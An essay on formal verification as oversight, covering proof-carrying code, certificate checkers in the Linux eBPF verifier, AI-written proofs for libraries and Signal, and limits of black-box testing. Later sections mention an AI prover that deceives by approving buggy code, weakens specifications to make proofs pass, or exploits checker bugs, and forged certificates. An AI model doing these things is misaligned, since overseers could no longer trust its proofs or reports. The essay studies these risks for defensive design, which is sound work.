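Because the host derives the statement to be proved from the code it received, nobody can get a harmful program approved by attaching a proof about a harmless one. Altering the program in transit usually changes the statement, so the old proof fails. If the proof still proves the new statement, the altered program is safe too. A digital signature gives a weaker guarantee, since it shows only who produced a program, and a trusted author can sign an unsafe one by mistake.

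In *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), Necula points out that the host has to trust only its own policy and the implementation of one simple checking algorithm. The 1996 checker was about five pages of C. The trusted base is everything that must be correct for a certificate to be reliable. It doesn't include the producer's tools for finding proofs, so those can be as large and unreliable as the producer likes.

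### The packet-filter experiment

Necula and Lee tested the method on packet filters, small programs that select which incoming network packets to pass to an application. Their policy let a filter read the packet and a 16-byte scratch area, write only to the scratch area, and jump only forwards in its own code, so that it always finishes. They wrote four filters by hand in assembly language.

| What the filter accepts | Instructions | Size with proof (bytes) | Checking time (ms) |
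|---|---|---|---|
| All IP packets | 8 | 385 | 0.78 |
| IP packets from one network | 15 | 516 | 1.07 |
| IP or ARP packets between two networks | 47 | 1,024 | 2.35 |
| TCP packets to one port | 28 | 814 | 1.71 |

The proofs were about three times as large as the code. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds, thousands of times longer than checking it, using a theorem prover that Necula and Lee call a toy. Sometimes the prover couldn't finish a proof until the programmer added a fact about arithmetic, which was then saved for later filters.

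The certified filters ran about ten times as fast as filters in the standard system of the time, the BSD Packet Filter, which interprets each filter and checks its memory accesses at run time. After 1,200 packets, the TCP filter had saved as much time as its proof took to check. The network that supplied the test data carried that many packets in little more than a second.

The ban on backward jumps also ruled out loops, which made the proofs much easier to find. Necula and Lee did certify one program with a loop, a checksum routine of 39 instructions. Checking its proof took 3.6 milliseconds, but the prover could not find what stays true from one pass of the loop to the next, so they had to write that part themselves. They warn that proofs can in principle grow exponentially with the length of a program, especially if it contains long sequences of conditional jumps, though none of their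 examples had this problem.

### A certificate for a program that never stops

A statement that stays true from one pass of a loop to the next is an invariant. With an invariant, a short certificate can cover a run that never ends. The following program lends out ten software licences, and its specification is that it never has more than ten on loan:

```
free = 10
lent = 0
repeat forever:
    wait for a request
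    if it is "borrow" and free > 0:
        free = free - 1
        lent = lent + 1
    if it is "return" and lent > 0:
        free = free + 1
        lent = lent - 1
```

Interval analysis can't certify this program. After the first borrowing, it records that free is in [9, 10] and lent is in [0, 1], but not that the two change together. The intervals therefore allow someone to return a licence while all ten are free, which would make eleven. The upper bounds on both variables then grow without limit, and the verifier returns "don't know".

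Suppose the producer supplies the invariant "free + lent = 10, and free is not negative". The verifier has three things to check:

- The invariant holds at the start, since 10 + 0 = 10.
- Every step preserves it. Borrowing and returning both leave the sum unchanged, and the program lends a licence only if free is at least 1, so free can't fall below 0.
- It excludes the bad state. If free is at least 0 and the sum is 10, lent is at most 10.

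In general, for a program that starts in state $s_0$ and can step from $s$ to $s'$, an invariant $I$ has to satisfy

$$I(s_0), \qquad I(s) \land (s \to s') \Rightarrow I(s'), \qquad I(s) \Rightarrow \neg\text{Bad}(s).$$

By induction, the program then never reaches a bad state, however long it runs and whatever requests arrive. The certificate proves this for all runs in one line, although no finite run could establish it.

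The specification would not have worked as the invariant. "At most ten are lent" is true at every moment, but it also allows a state with five free and ten lent, from which one more borrowing makes eleven. The program never reaches that state, but the checker can't establish this from the specification alone. The producer has to find a stronger statement that every step preserves, which is usually the hard part of verifying a program with loops.

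Every safe program trivially has an invariant, the set of all states it ever reaches. The hard part is describing that set so that a checker can confirm all three conditions. For the program that opens the safe if it finds a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, the description "the program reaches this state after some number of steps" immediately meets the first two conditions, but showing that it excludes the open safe means proving the conjecture.

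Necula uses invariants in the same way for machine code. The producer marks points in the program and supplies an invariant for each. The statement to be proved has one part per invariant. A false or weak invariant does not endanger the host, because it makes some part of the statement unprovable.

### What certificates change

A verifier without a deadline wouldn't need the prover. It could run the checker on every possible text in order of length, and it would eventually find a valid certificate if the program has one. So receiving certificates from a prover doesn't let a verifier certify any program that it couldn't, in principle, certify alone. This is also why, as Pérez-Acle proved, certificates can cover only semi-decidable properties.

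Certificates do reduce the host's work. One of the certificates for the Linux kernel described below is 852 bytes long, and there are about 10²⁰⁵² texts of that length. No sensible verifier would search them one by one. Good theorem provers find such a proof quickly, but they are very large programs. A host that searched for its own proofs would have to run one of these provers and either check the result or trust it. With certificates, the producer does the search and the host only reads a finite text, so the host always finishes. A host with a fixed time limit can therefore certify many programs that it could not have certified alone.

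Some safe programs have no certificate in a given sound proof system. If they all had one, a search through the system's proofs would eventually confirm every safe program, which is impossible because safety is not semi-decidable. This is a form of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which Gumbau Mezquita uses to conclude that an AI system can be safe even if the verifier's formal framework cannot prove it.

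The limit applies to one proof system at a time. The program that searches for a contradiction in ZFC has no proof of safety in ZFC (if ZFC is consistent), but it has a very short one in the system that adds "ZFC is consistent" as an axiom. The new system still can't prove some other safe programs safe, and the host has to trust the extra axiom. The host could certify any single program by adding its safety as an axiom, but the certificate would be worthless.

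Other safe programs have proofs that are far too long to use. Suppose we could compute, from a program's length, an upper limit on the length of its shortest safety proof, if it has one. A verifier could then check every text up to that limit and abstain if none was a proof. Because this verifier is sound, the diagonal program built from it would receive "don't know" and stop. A record of this finite run proves that the diagonal program is safe, so it must have a proof within the limit, which the verifier would have found. This is a contradiction, so for any computable function of program length, some provably safe program needs a longer proof than the function allows.

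Gumbau Mezquita counts proof-carrying code among the "structural sacrifices" that containing an advanced AI requires. Safe programs are rejected if their producers can't find a proof, but a producer can often change the program to make it easier to prove safe. Necula suggests inserting run-time checks in strategic places. If a program tests an array index just before using it, the proof no longer has to show that the index is always in range. The test slows the program slightly, and it works only if the program can do something harmless when the test fails.

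### Harmless programs that the Linux kernel rejects

Linux now runs user-supplied code in its kernel on a large scale, in areas such as networking and cloud computing. It does this through eBPF (extended Berkeley Packet Filter), a descendant of the interpreter that Necula and Lee compared their filters with. Before the kernel loads an eBPF program, its built-in verifier must establish that the program accesses only permitted memory and terminates on every input.

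*Keel* (Cai, Chang and Nagarakatte, 2026) explains that the eBPF verifier uses abstract interpretation. The verifier follows the paths through a program and tracks, for each register, intervals of possible values and which bits are certainly 0 or 1. It rejects the program if it can't show that an operation is safe, so a rejection can mean that the program is unsafe or only that the verifier couldn't prove it safe.

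In their example, the verifier rejects a harmless program that writes two records, one after the other, into an 800-byte buffer. The first record takes up s bytes, where s is between 0 and 800. The second starts at byte s and is at most 800 − s bytes long, so it ends at byte 800 at the latest. The verifier notes that the second record's start and length each lie in [0, 800], adds the two intervals, and concludes that the write might reach byte 1,600. As with the licences, it has lost the information that two numbers always add up to the same total.

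Developers often can't tell why the verifier rejected a program. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which reproduced 235 rejections, reports that the error message shows where verification stopped, not where the program lost the information that the proof needed. A change by the programmer or the compiler can also make the verifier reject a program it had accepted, even if the change doesn't affect the program's behaviour.

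An analysis that tracks relations between variables would accept the buffer program, but it would make the verifier slower and add complicated code to the kernel. Sun and Su (2025), in *Prove It to the Kernel*, leave the existing analysis in place and let the software that loads the program supply a proof at the point where the analysis fails. In their system, the eBPF Certificate Framework (BCF), the kernel first traces back which instructions led to the failed check. It then writes down what those instructions compute as exact formulas, without rounding anything to intervals. For the buffer, leaving aside conversions between 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, the result is

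$$0 \le s \le 800 \;\land\; s + (800 - s) > 800.$$

The kernel gives the loading software, which runs outside the kernel, the condition under which the program would take this path and violate the check. There, a general-purpose solver called cvc5 looks for a proof that the condition can never be true. The kernel checks that proof, corrects its own bounds and continues the analysis from where it stopped.

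The proof for the buffer has 33 steps and takes up the 852 bytes mentioned above. Twenty of the steps only deal with the conversions. The important ones show that s + (800 − s) is 800 and that 800 is not greater than 800.

Proofs can be much longer even when the fact is easy for a person to see. In another example, a program computes a number that can only be 0 or −134 and then takes a branch if the number is −136. The verifier's approximation allows −136, so the verifier examines the branch, finds an error there and rejects the program. The proof that the branch can never run has 715 steps and takes up 17,244 bytes.

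Sun (2025) proposed the system to the kernel's developers in *bpf: Introduce proof-based verifier enhancement* and reported that it accepted 403 of 512 programs that the kernel had rejected, or 79%. The proofs ranged from 168 bytes to 8.4 megabytes, and the largest took up to about 3 seconds to check. The solver has more than 500,000 lines of code, but it runs outside the kernel, which needs only a proof checker of about 5,000 lines.

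The 79% depends on how Sun chose the programs. Alexei Starovoitov, one of the kernel's maintainers, looked through many of the program files in Sun's collection and found that many of the failures were similar. In a first reply (2025) to the proposal, he asked which weaknesses of the verifier it addressed beyond the three described in the paper. Sun answered (2025) that the collection had 1,588 files, many compiled from the same source code with different settings, and that the 512 were those that made the verifier carry out different analyses. He had only a rough list of error messages for the causes of the failures. The result shows that proofs help with many real rejections, but the success rate could be quite different for another set of programs.

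A related system, Proof-Carrying BPF, is closer to Necula and Lee's original design. The compiler runs a copy of the kernel's analysis in advance, predicts where that analysis will fail, and includes the necessary proofs in the program file.

BCF repairs the analysis at individual points, but the kernel still has to work out what happens in loops. *Proof-Carrying Verification for eBPF* (Fink, 2026) proposes including the loop invariants in the certificate too. The kernel would then make the three checks from the licence example instead of following the loop repeatedly. Fink and his colleagues have a prototype for a subset of eBPF programs, and in early experiments it did particularly well on larger programs.

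### Mistakes in the checker

All of this relies on the checker, and Cai and colleagues found 13 bugs in BCF's checker while trying to verify it formally. Some of its rules for rewriting formulas were wrong, and for some kinds of proof step it accepted the prover's conclusion without checking anything. The 33-step proof for the buffer contains one such step. That proof is harmless because its conclusion is true, but Cai and colleagues also forged certificates for false conclusions, and the checker accepted them. An attacker could have used such certificates to get an unsafe program into the kernel.

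Rejecting a correct certificate does less harm than accepting an incorrect one. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026), which describes checkers for the output of untrusted solvers, notes that such a rejection reduces coverage but never compromises soundness. BCF's checker also rejected 16 valid certificates.

Keel, the replacement that Cai and colleagues wrote, comes with a proof in the proof-checking program Lean that it accepts a certificate only if the condition is impossible. The proof also covers memory errors and guarantees that checking time grows at most in proportion to input size, so a malicious certificate cannot stall the kernel. In their tests, Keel accepted every genuine certificate, including the 16 that the old checker wrongly rejected. Inside the kernel, it runs 1.3 times as fast as the old checker.

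Keel's guarantee still depends on a trusted base. The eBPF verifier must derive the right condition from the program, the formal descriptions of machine arithmetic, the C language and the kernel's functions must be accurate, and the C compiler must work correctly. If the verifier derives the wrong condition, even a correct checker will accept a valid proof of it.

### Does complexity put safety out of reach of proof?

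Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, claims a further limit that would apply even to verifying a single output. The paper encodes one interaction with an AI system as a string x that contains the input, the system's output and a policy. The string complies if the output satisfies the policy on that input. For a self-driving car, the input might be the scene around the car, the output a steering decision, and the policy a minimum stopping distance.

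The Kolmogorov complexity of a string, K(x), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have a low complexity because a short loop prints them, while the results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits. Hasan's theorem is that for any sound proof system there is a threshold such that, for every n above it, the system proves no statement of the form

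$$x \text{ complies} \;\land\; K(x) > n.$$

The proof is correct and works like the earlier argument about programs that search for short descriptions of strings. If the system proved such statements for arbitrarily large n, a program shorter than n bits could search the proofs for one and print its x, so K(x) would be less than n after all.

This argument does not depend on compliance. The proof would still hold if we replaced "x complies" with "1 = 1", because the system already fails to prove K(x) > n. Gregory Chaitin published that result in 1974, and Hasan cites it as a starting point.

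Hasan then concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant cases above any given complexity. This does not follow, because a system that can't prove two claims together may still be able to prove the first one alone, and a verifier of compliance doesn't need to prove anything about complexity.

Suppose the policy is that the car must not choose a speed above 50 km/h, and the input is a camera image. Random noise in the image can give x a complexity of millions of bits. If the chosen speed is 43, the proof of compliance consists of reading that number from the output and checking that it is at most 50. If the policy and the speed take up a fixed number of bits, the example also meets Hasan's one assumption about policies, which is that compliant strings make up at least some fixed share of all strings at infinitely many lengths.

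The same reasoning works whenever compliance is decidable. Some procedure then gives the right answer for every x, and any formal system capable of basic arithmetic can express a record of the calculation as a proof. Every compliant x has such a proof, however complex x is. Compliance with the policies Hasan mentions, such as collision avoidance and stopping distances, is decidable if they concern one recorded scene and one planned movement.

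If the output is a program and the policy is a never-property, some compliant programs have no proof of compliance. This follows from Gödel's theorem, not from the programs' complexity. A harmless one-line program followed by a million random characters in a comment has high complexity but is easy to prove safe. The 748-state Turing machine that searches for a contradiction in ZFC fits into a few kilobytes, yet ZFC can't prove that it runs forever.

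Hasan recommends attaching to each output a proof that it complies. This is good advice, but it would not solve the problem if the paper's conclusion were right. The paper already defines a verifier as something that checks supplied proofs, so any case this verifier could not certify would have no proof to attach.

Certificates for single actions can also establish a never-property. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an AI agent must supply, with each action, a proof that the action's effects preserve a contract. The contract works like the invariant of the licence program, except that the agent proves each step separately when it proposes it. If the contract holds at the start and no action goes ahead without a valid proof, the contract holds throughout, and nobody has to analyse the agent's own code. The guarantee covers only effects included in the model of the agent's surroundings,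 and the agent cannot take a harmless action if it finds no proof for it.

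## Certificates written by AI systems

Necula and Lee's theorem prover took only seconds to find a proof for a short packet filter, but for larger programs people had to write much of the proof themselves. A well-known example is the proof that seL4, a small operating-system kernel of about 8,700 lines of C, behaves exactly as specified. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that this proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or 23 lines for each line of code. Few companies could do that much work for a product that they change every week, so an overseer who demanded certificates for ordinary software would have received almost none.

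In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that language models would change this, because writing proofs is one of the tasks they suit best. One test was *lf-lean*, a project by the formal methods company Theorem. AI models translated the 1,276 statements of a textbook on program proofs into Lean and proved the translations correct. The models completed 97% on their own. People then spent about two working days on six very hard statements, after which the models finished the rest. Theorem estimates that doing the whole task by hand would have taken nearly three person-years.

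### Turning crash tests into proofs

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and Theorem published a much larger study, in which Anthropic's language model Claude wrote proofs about 123 open-source libraries. The specifications in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) came from tests that already existed. All the libraries belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests software by fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of partly random inputs and recording any that crash it. Each library has small test programs, called entry points, that pass these inputs to it. For a library that reads documents, an entry point might look like this:

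```
test(input):
    document = parse(input)
    if parsing succeeded: release the document's memory
    exit normally
```

Fuzzing can find an input that crashes this program, but it can't show that there is none. Claude's task was to prove that there is none below a certain size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property. For any input under 64 MB, the compiled program exits normally, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that the programmer has written into the code). In symbols, for a test program $p$,

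$$\forall w:\; |w| < 64\text{ MB} \Rightarrow p \text{ exits normally on } w.$$

Claude proved this for 239 entry points in a few weeks. It wrote the proofs in Rocq (formerly Coq), and Rocq's kernel, the small core that checks proofs, accepted them.

This property is decidable in principle because the study limits input size and gives each program a fixed amount of memory. But the number of possible inputs under 64 MB has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could try them all. A proof covers all of them at once, just as the invariant of the licence program covered every sequence of requests.

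Starting from existing tests meant that nobody had to work out what each of the 123 libraries is supposed to do, but it also makes the specification weak. If `parse` rejected every document it received, the test program would still exit normally and the proof would still succeed. In a stronger result, Claude proved that the Linux kernel's code for zlib, a common compression format, conforms to the format's published standard, according to OpenNET's Russian-language news report *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

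The proofs are about compiled programs, in the instruction set of RISC-V processors, rather than source code. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) gives two advantages of this approach. Nobody has to trust the compiler, because the proof is about its output. One formal description of the machine also works for programs in every language, and it is presumably simpler than a description of a language like C.

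Working at this level makes the proofs very long. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total in its title. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. Since one line of C usually compiles to several instructions, these proofs are longer relative to program size than seL4's, although they establish much less. *Benchmarking crimes meet formal verification* (2025) warns that such ratios are a misleading measure of a verification project's efficiency. Length also matters less than it did when specialists wrote the proofs, because generating and checking each line now takes computing time instead of a specialist's time.

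Trying to prove that a program never crashes can also reveal that it does. A proof has to cover every input, so the attempt fails if any input causes a crash, even one that a fuzzer would almost never produce. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, and Anthropic says some of them had gone undetected for years. One of the bugs was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. An overseer therefore learns more from a failed proof than from a rejection by the eBPF verifier, which often leaves the developer unsure what went wrong.

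The figure of 239 entry points counts only successes, so it doesn't give the coverage. Anthropic also published specifications for programs that Claude could not prove safe. Some of the proofs may apply only to a repaired version of a library and wouldn't protect anyone still running the old one. The study also assumes that each program runs as a single thread and includes all the code it needs, so it doesn't cover errors caused by threads interfering with each other.

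### Proving that messages stay secret

Google DeepMind's *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, November 2026) used AI agents to prove a harder kind of property. The proofs concern the security of libsignal, the library that implements the encryption of the messaging app Signal. One property is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages. Another is post-compromise security, which means that a conversation becomes secret again after such a theft, once the two sides have exchanged new keys. The proofs also cover authentication and the secrecy of the handshake in which two devices first agree on a key. They are the first to connect guarantees about a widely used cryptographic protocol to the unmodified code that implements it.

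AlphaProof Code divides the work into separate jobs:

1. An agent writes the specification in Lean under human guidance. Human experts decide what the proofs must establish.
2. A team of prover agents searches for proofs without human help.
3. A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel confirms that it proves the approved specification.

The last condition matters because a prover that can't prove a statement might prove a different one instead. Suppose the specification is "an attacker never learns the key". A prover that could edit the definition of "learns" could make the statement trivially true, and one that could add axioms could assume it. Proof-carrying code has the same protection because the host derives the statement that the producer must prove.

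Anthropic took similar precautions in a pure mathematics project. In *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, using about six billion tokens (the short pieces of text that a language model produces). A separate program then confirmed that the final theorem was the one in Lean's standard mathematical library, and the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms.

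The proofs about Signal run to about 6.5 million lines. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026), the company's announcement, gives the more cautious figure of over three million. The proofs depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a formal description of AArch64, the 64-bit instruction set of Arm processors. That is about 250 lines of proof, which nobody needs to read, for each line that people have to trust. According to *AlphaProof Code* (Schock, 2026), the work took four weeks, and people had to review only about 1% of the code.

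Even so, 26,000 lines would fill a book of about 500 pages, while Necula and Lee's checker took up five pages. Much of the difference comes from the property being proved. "Writes only to its own scratch area" takes a few lines to define, but post-compromise security requires a description of the protocol, of what the attacker can do, and of when a stolen key stops being useful. Cryptographic proofs also need their own assumptions. Symbolic proofs treat encryption as unbreakable without the right key, and computational proofs assume that no attacker can solve certain mathematical problems in a reasonable time. Chaudhuri and colleagues give proofs of both kinds.

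To test the method, DeepMind took two bugs that Signal had already fixed and put them back into a separate copy of the code. Both times, Schock reports, the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is good evidence about the specification as well as the provers, because the altered versions would have satisfied a specification too weak to exclude these bugs. But two known bugs are a small sample, and the specification could still miss others.

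EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) reports that the agents verified a test program for one-to-one sessions and messages, not all of libsignal. The result also doesn't protect against an attacker who can read the phone's screen, since that attacker doesn't need to break the encryption.

### Why the prover's motives don't matter

Both studies relied on language models, which make mistakes and could in principle deceive. Kleppmann argues that it doesn't matter if a model hallucinates nonsense, because the checker rejects the invalid proof and the model has to try again. The same argument applies to a dishonest model, because the checker examines only the proof, and a sound proof system has no valid proofs of false statements. An overseer who asks a model to review code lacks this protection, because a dishonest model can deliberately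 approve code that contains a bug.

A dishonest prover can still refuse to find proofs, which lowers coverage. It can also do harm through any work that the checker doesn't examine. In Anthropic's study, for example, Claude repaired bugs, and a badly written repair could make a library silently lose part of certain documents while the proof that the library never crashes remained valid. Someone therefore has to review the repairs like any other code change.

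The argument also assumes that the checker is correct, but checkers have bugs, as Linux's certificate checker did. Keles notes that people discussing new Lean proofs now consider the possibility that a language model has exploited a bug in Lean's kernel.

With AI provers, an overseer can now ask the developer of a compression library for a certificate and expect to get one, although the theoretical limits on certificates still apply.

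### Correct proofs of the wrong statement

Now that proofs are easy to produce, more of the risk comes from wrong specifications. The best measurement of how often specifications are wrong comes from an audit of CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems that tests whether AI systems can write verified code in Lean. Each problem has an English description and a reference specification written by a person. The AI system writes its own specification from the description and proves it equivalent to the reference. It then writes a program and proves that the program meets the reference. In the original evaluation, the best systems completed every step for 1 of the 161 problems.

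*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) tested agents built on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on the problems. The best agent solved 59 by CLEVER's own criterion. The agents rarely failed because they couldn't find a proof. More often, they reported that the reference specification was wrong. The audit counted 80 wrong reference specifications, half of the total, and the CLEVER team reviewed and accepted every finding. The best agent succeeded on 96.2% of the problems whose fixed parts were sound.

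Lean had accepted all 80 faulty specifications, because a specification can be well-formed and still not mean what its author intended. Many of the reference specifications were too weak. For example, a specification of sorting might require that the output be in ascending order but not that it contain the same numbers as the input. A program that always returns an empty list would then be provably correct. Automated testing by other researchers had flagged only 18 of CLEVER's problems as defective.

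Some of the mismatches come from ambiguous English descriptions. For 13 further problems, the agent's reading differed from the reference, but both were defensible. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude for every admissible reading of the 105 problems it had not matched on the previous attempt. It produced 290 candidate specifications, only 15 of which were equivalent to the reference. Proving two specifications equivalent isn't a reliable test either, because any two specifications that no program can satisfy are trivially equivalent.

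The specifications for Signal received more scrutiny than a benchmark's. Signal's staff commented on the method, and the result was tested with the reintroduced bugs, so half is a poor estimate of the error rate in a serious project. But careful people got many of CLEVER's problems wrong even though they are short exercises, so an overseer shouldn't assume that 26,000 lines are free of such errors just because experts approved them.

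AI systems make similar mistakes when they translate a claim into a formal language. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an example from a benchmark called FaithformBench. Researchers gave an AI translator a deliberately false algebra step, that if $3^x = 5$ then $3^{x+2} = 51$. (The right answer is 9 × 5 = 45.) The translator wrote the step in Lean but declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies $3^x = 5$, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable. Software specifications can fail in the same way. If a specification covers only inputs that meet certain conditions, and no input can meet them, every program satisfies it.

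Such errors are common. Tolmach and Klaus cite an agent whose translations of graduate-level mathematics compiled in 89.5% of cases but were faithful in only 60.5%. In *AIProver*, Ganesh (2026) reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, faithfully translated 41.9% of a set of research-level theorems and their proofs. With Ganesh's system, which returns diagnoses of what went wrong, this rose to 79.8%. Even then, an overseer who relied on the translations would be misled about one time in five.

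Tolmach and Klaus, of the verification company Runtime Verification, also warn that an agent rewarded when the proof succeeds has a reason to weaken the statement instead of reporting a bug. The checker can't detect this, because the proof of the weaker statement is valid. Letting one untrusted system write both the specification and the proof therefore removes most of the checker's protection, unless someone reviews the specification independently.

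### The program, the model and the machine

A proof can also be about the wrong program. When a language model reads code and rewrites it in a formal language, the proof concerns the rewritten version, which may omit an error or simplify a detail. Tolmach and Klaus cite a test in which researchers asked Claude to describe how etcd, a database that runs on several computers, implements the Raft algorithm. Claude returned essentially the description in the appendix of the original Raft paper, which passed every formal check but had little to do with etcd. Across leading models, the descriptions in this test scored nearly 100% for syntax and about 46% for agreement with the real code.

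Both big 2026 studies avoid this problem by reasoning directly about machine code. Another solution is to prove that the program and the model behave identically. In category.xyz's *Finding bugs that frontier models miss*, engineers used Rocq to prove a property of a model of a blockchain's payment checks, and found a design error before anyone had written the code. Later they proved that the finished C++ function is equivalent to the model. Where such a proof takes too much work, Tolmach and Klaus suggest running the model and the program on the same generated inputs and comparing the results, which catches some differences.

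Proofs about machine code need a description of the machine. Anthropic's study relies on the correctness of its models of the RISC-V processor and of how Linux treats a running program, and Keles considers this still a huge amount to trust. If the model of Linux is wrong about what happens when a program asks for more memory, a certified program could crash on a real computer. The Ethereum Foundation's list of what one must trust in a Lean proof about another RISC-V system includes the official description of the instruction set, the tools that translate it into Lean, and the statement of the theorem. Developers can share the description of a processor between projects, so they have more chances to find errors in it than in a specification written for one library, which gets much less use.

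The proofs also cover only the versions of the 123 libraries compiled for RISC-V. Most servers and personal computers use other processors, so they run different compiled versions. The proofs are strong evidence that those versions don't crash either, but a compiler bug could affect one version and not another. DeepMind chose AArch64, which is closer to everyday use because nearly all phones have Arm processors.

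jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes how Claude helped test a program whose correctness had been proved in Lean. In 105 million runs, the program's own code produced no memory errors. The testing did find two bugs, both outside what the proofs covered, which gives some idea of where the remaining bugs tend to be. One was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. This result is encouraging for the proofs, though an attacker could have exploited either bug.

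Keles wants people to stop calling software "formally verified" and instead name the properties they have proved and everything they had to trust. Readers could once take some of this on faith, because a proof like seL4's took so much work that its developers were unlikely to spend it on a trivial property, and other researchers examined it for years afterwards. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "verified" software by a thousand, and no community of reviewers can give that much material the same attention. Anthropic and DeepMind published the limits of their proofs, but a developer who wants to impress an overseer may be less careful.

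### From ordinary software to AI systems

The programs in these studies are ordinary software, such as document readers and encryption code, and developers have started to apply the same methods to the ordinary software that AI systems run on. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, had Claude Opus 5.5 write formal models of the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building AI agents. Tolmach and Klaus report that a couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of bug fixes, and that some of the bugs depended on the exact timing of events. They point out that such a run is effective at finding bugs but doesn't establish that the code is correct.

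Even a complete proof about such a toolkit would not cover the trained model. The proof would treat the model's output as an arbitrary input, much as the crash proofs treat a document. It could show that the toolkit always prompts the user before deleting a file, whatever text the model produces, but not that the model will only request to delete files the user no longer needs.

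## Asking the system questions and checking its answers one at a time

A proof about an agent's toolkit doesn't cover the trained model, and many overseers can't look inside the model at all. A customer or a regulator may only be able to send it inputs and read its outputs. They then have to infer from those outputs what the system would do on every other input.

### One bad input among 2ⁿ

Suppose that a system accepts inputs of n bits and behaves well on all 2ⁿ of them, except possibly one. An overseer wants to know whether the bad input exists. Until a question hits that input, every answer is what a safe system would have given, so the answers don't help the overseer choose the next question. If the overseer leaves out even one input, a safe system and a system that misbehaves only on that input give identical answers, and the overseer has to give both the same verdict. The overseer therefore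 needs all 2ⁿ questions to be certain that no bad input exists. Choosing questions at random barely helps, because q different questions hit the bad input with probability q/2ⁿ, so even a 50% chance of finding it requires testing half of all inputs.

For n = 100, a message of 12 or 13 characters, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ inputs. At a billion questions per second, trying them all would take 40 trillion years.

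Questions are much more informative about common faults than about rare ones. If a system misbehaves on at least one input in 1,000, the chance that 7,000 random questions all miss the fault is below 0.1%. This works only if the overseer draws the questions from the same mix of inputs that users will send. It also does not protect against someone who knows the bad input and sends it on purpose.

### Reading the code of a program that always halts

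A verifier that must always answer correctly gains very little from access to a program's code, even for programs that always halt. This follows from a theorem that Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield published in the 1950s and that Tseitin found independently. Hoyrup and Rojas (2014) explain in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* that a machine that has to decide a property from a program's code can do no better than run the program.

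Suppose a verifier V correctly decides, for every program that always halts, whether the function it computes has some property. Then each such program has a finite list of inputs for which V gives the same verdict to any other always-halting program with the same outputs on that list, whatever it does on other inputs. A verifier can decide whether an always-halting program returns 4 on input 2, but not whether it ever returns 13, because no finite list of inputs can show that it never does.

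For the second property, a variant of the program D gives a direct proof. Like D, the program E has access to its own text:

```
E(x):
  run V on the text of E for x steps
  if V has answered "never returns 13" by then: return 13
  otherwise: return 0
```

E always halts, because it runs V for only x steps. V is wrong about E whichever answer it gives. If V answers "never returns 13", E returns 13 on every large enough input. If V answers the opposite, E returns 0 on every input.

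This theorem does not apply to verifiers that may abstain. Interval analysis, for example, can certify one program and abstain on another that behaves identically. Such a verifier can cover infinitely many inputs by reading the code, which no number of questions could do.

The code also helps a verifier that only has to confirm the true cases and may run forever on the others, as Friedberg showed in 1958. In Hoyrup and Rojas's version of his example, a function has the property if it returns 0 on every input, or if the first input n where it returns something else is compressible, meaning that some program shorter than n's binary digits prints n. A verifier that can only ask questions can never confirm the property for the function that always returns 0, because the next answer might be the first nonzero one, at an incompressible n.

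A verifier that has the program's code, p bits long, can stop asking after roughly 2ᵖ inputs. If every answer so far is 0, the first exception n, if there is one, has more than p binary digits. The program and a short instruction to find its first non-zero output together describe n in fewer bits than n itself has. So the function has the property whether or not an exception exists. Hoyrup and Rojas prove that, for confirming properties of this kind, the only useful information the code adds to the answers is an upper limit on the length of the shortest program for the function.

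### A trilemma for verifiers with two verdicts

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues more broadly, partly from the limits of questioning, that no verifier that returns either "aligned" or "unaligned" can be sound, complete and tractable at once. "Tractable" here means that the verifier's running time grows at most polynomially with the length of the system's parameters.

The paper's first argument is computational. Verifying neural networks is NP-hard, meaning that a fast general method would also give fast solutions to thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. For systems that can run any program, verification is undecidable. The second argument, which Agarwal calls the statistical barrier, is that a tractable verifier can ask only finitely many questions, and the answers don't determine what the system does on infinitely many inputs.

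Agarwal illustrates both with a simple classifier that takes a number x between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if x is greater than a threshold θ, and 0 otherwise. The classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two values, so a verifier that doesn't ask about an input in that range can't tell them apart.

But a verifier that knows the specification would ask about x = 0.05. The first classifier outputs 1 and the second outputs 0. This one question gives the right verdict for every θ except 0.05, where the classifier is aligned but outputs 0, as misaligned classifiers with slightly larger θ do. A verifier that reads θ and compares it with 0.05 gets that case right too, and is sound, complete and very fast.

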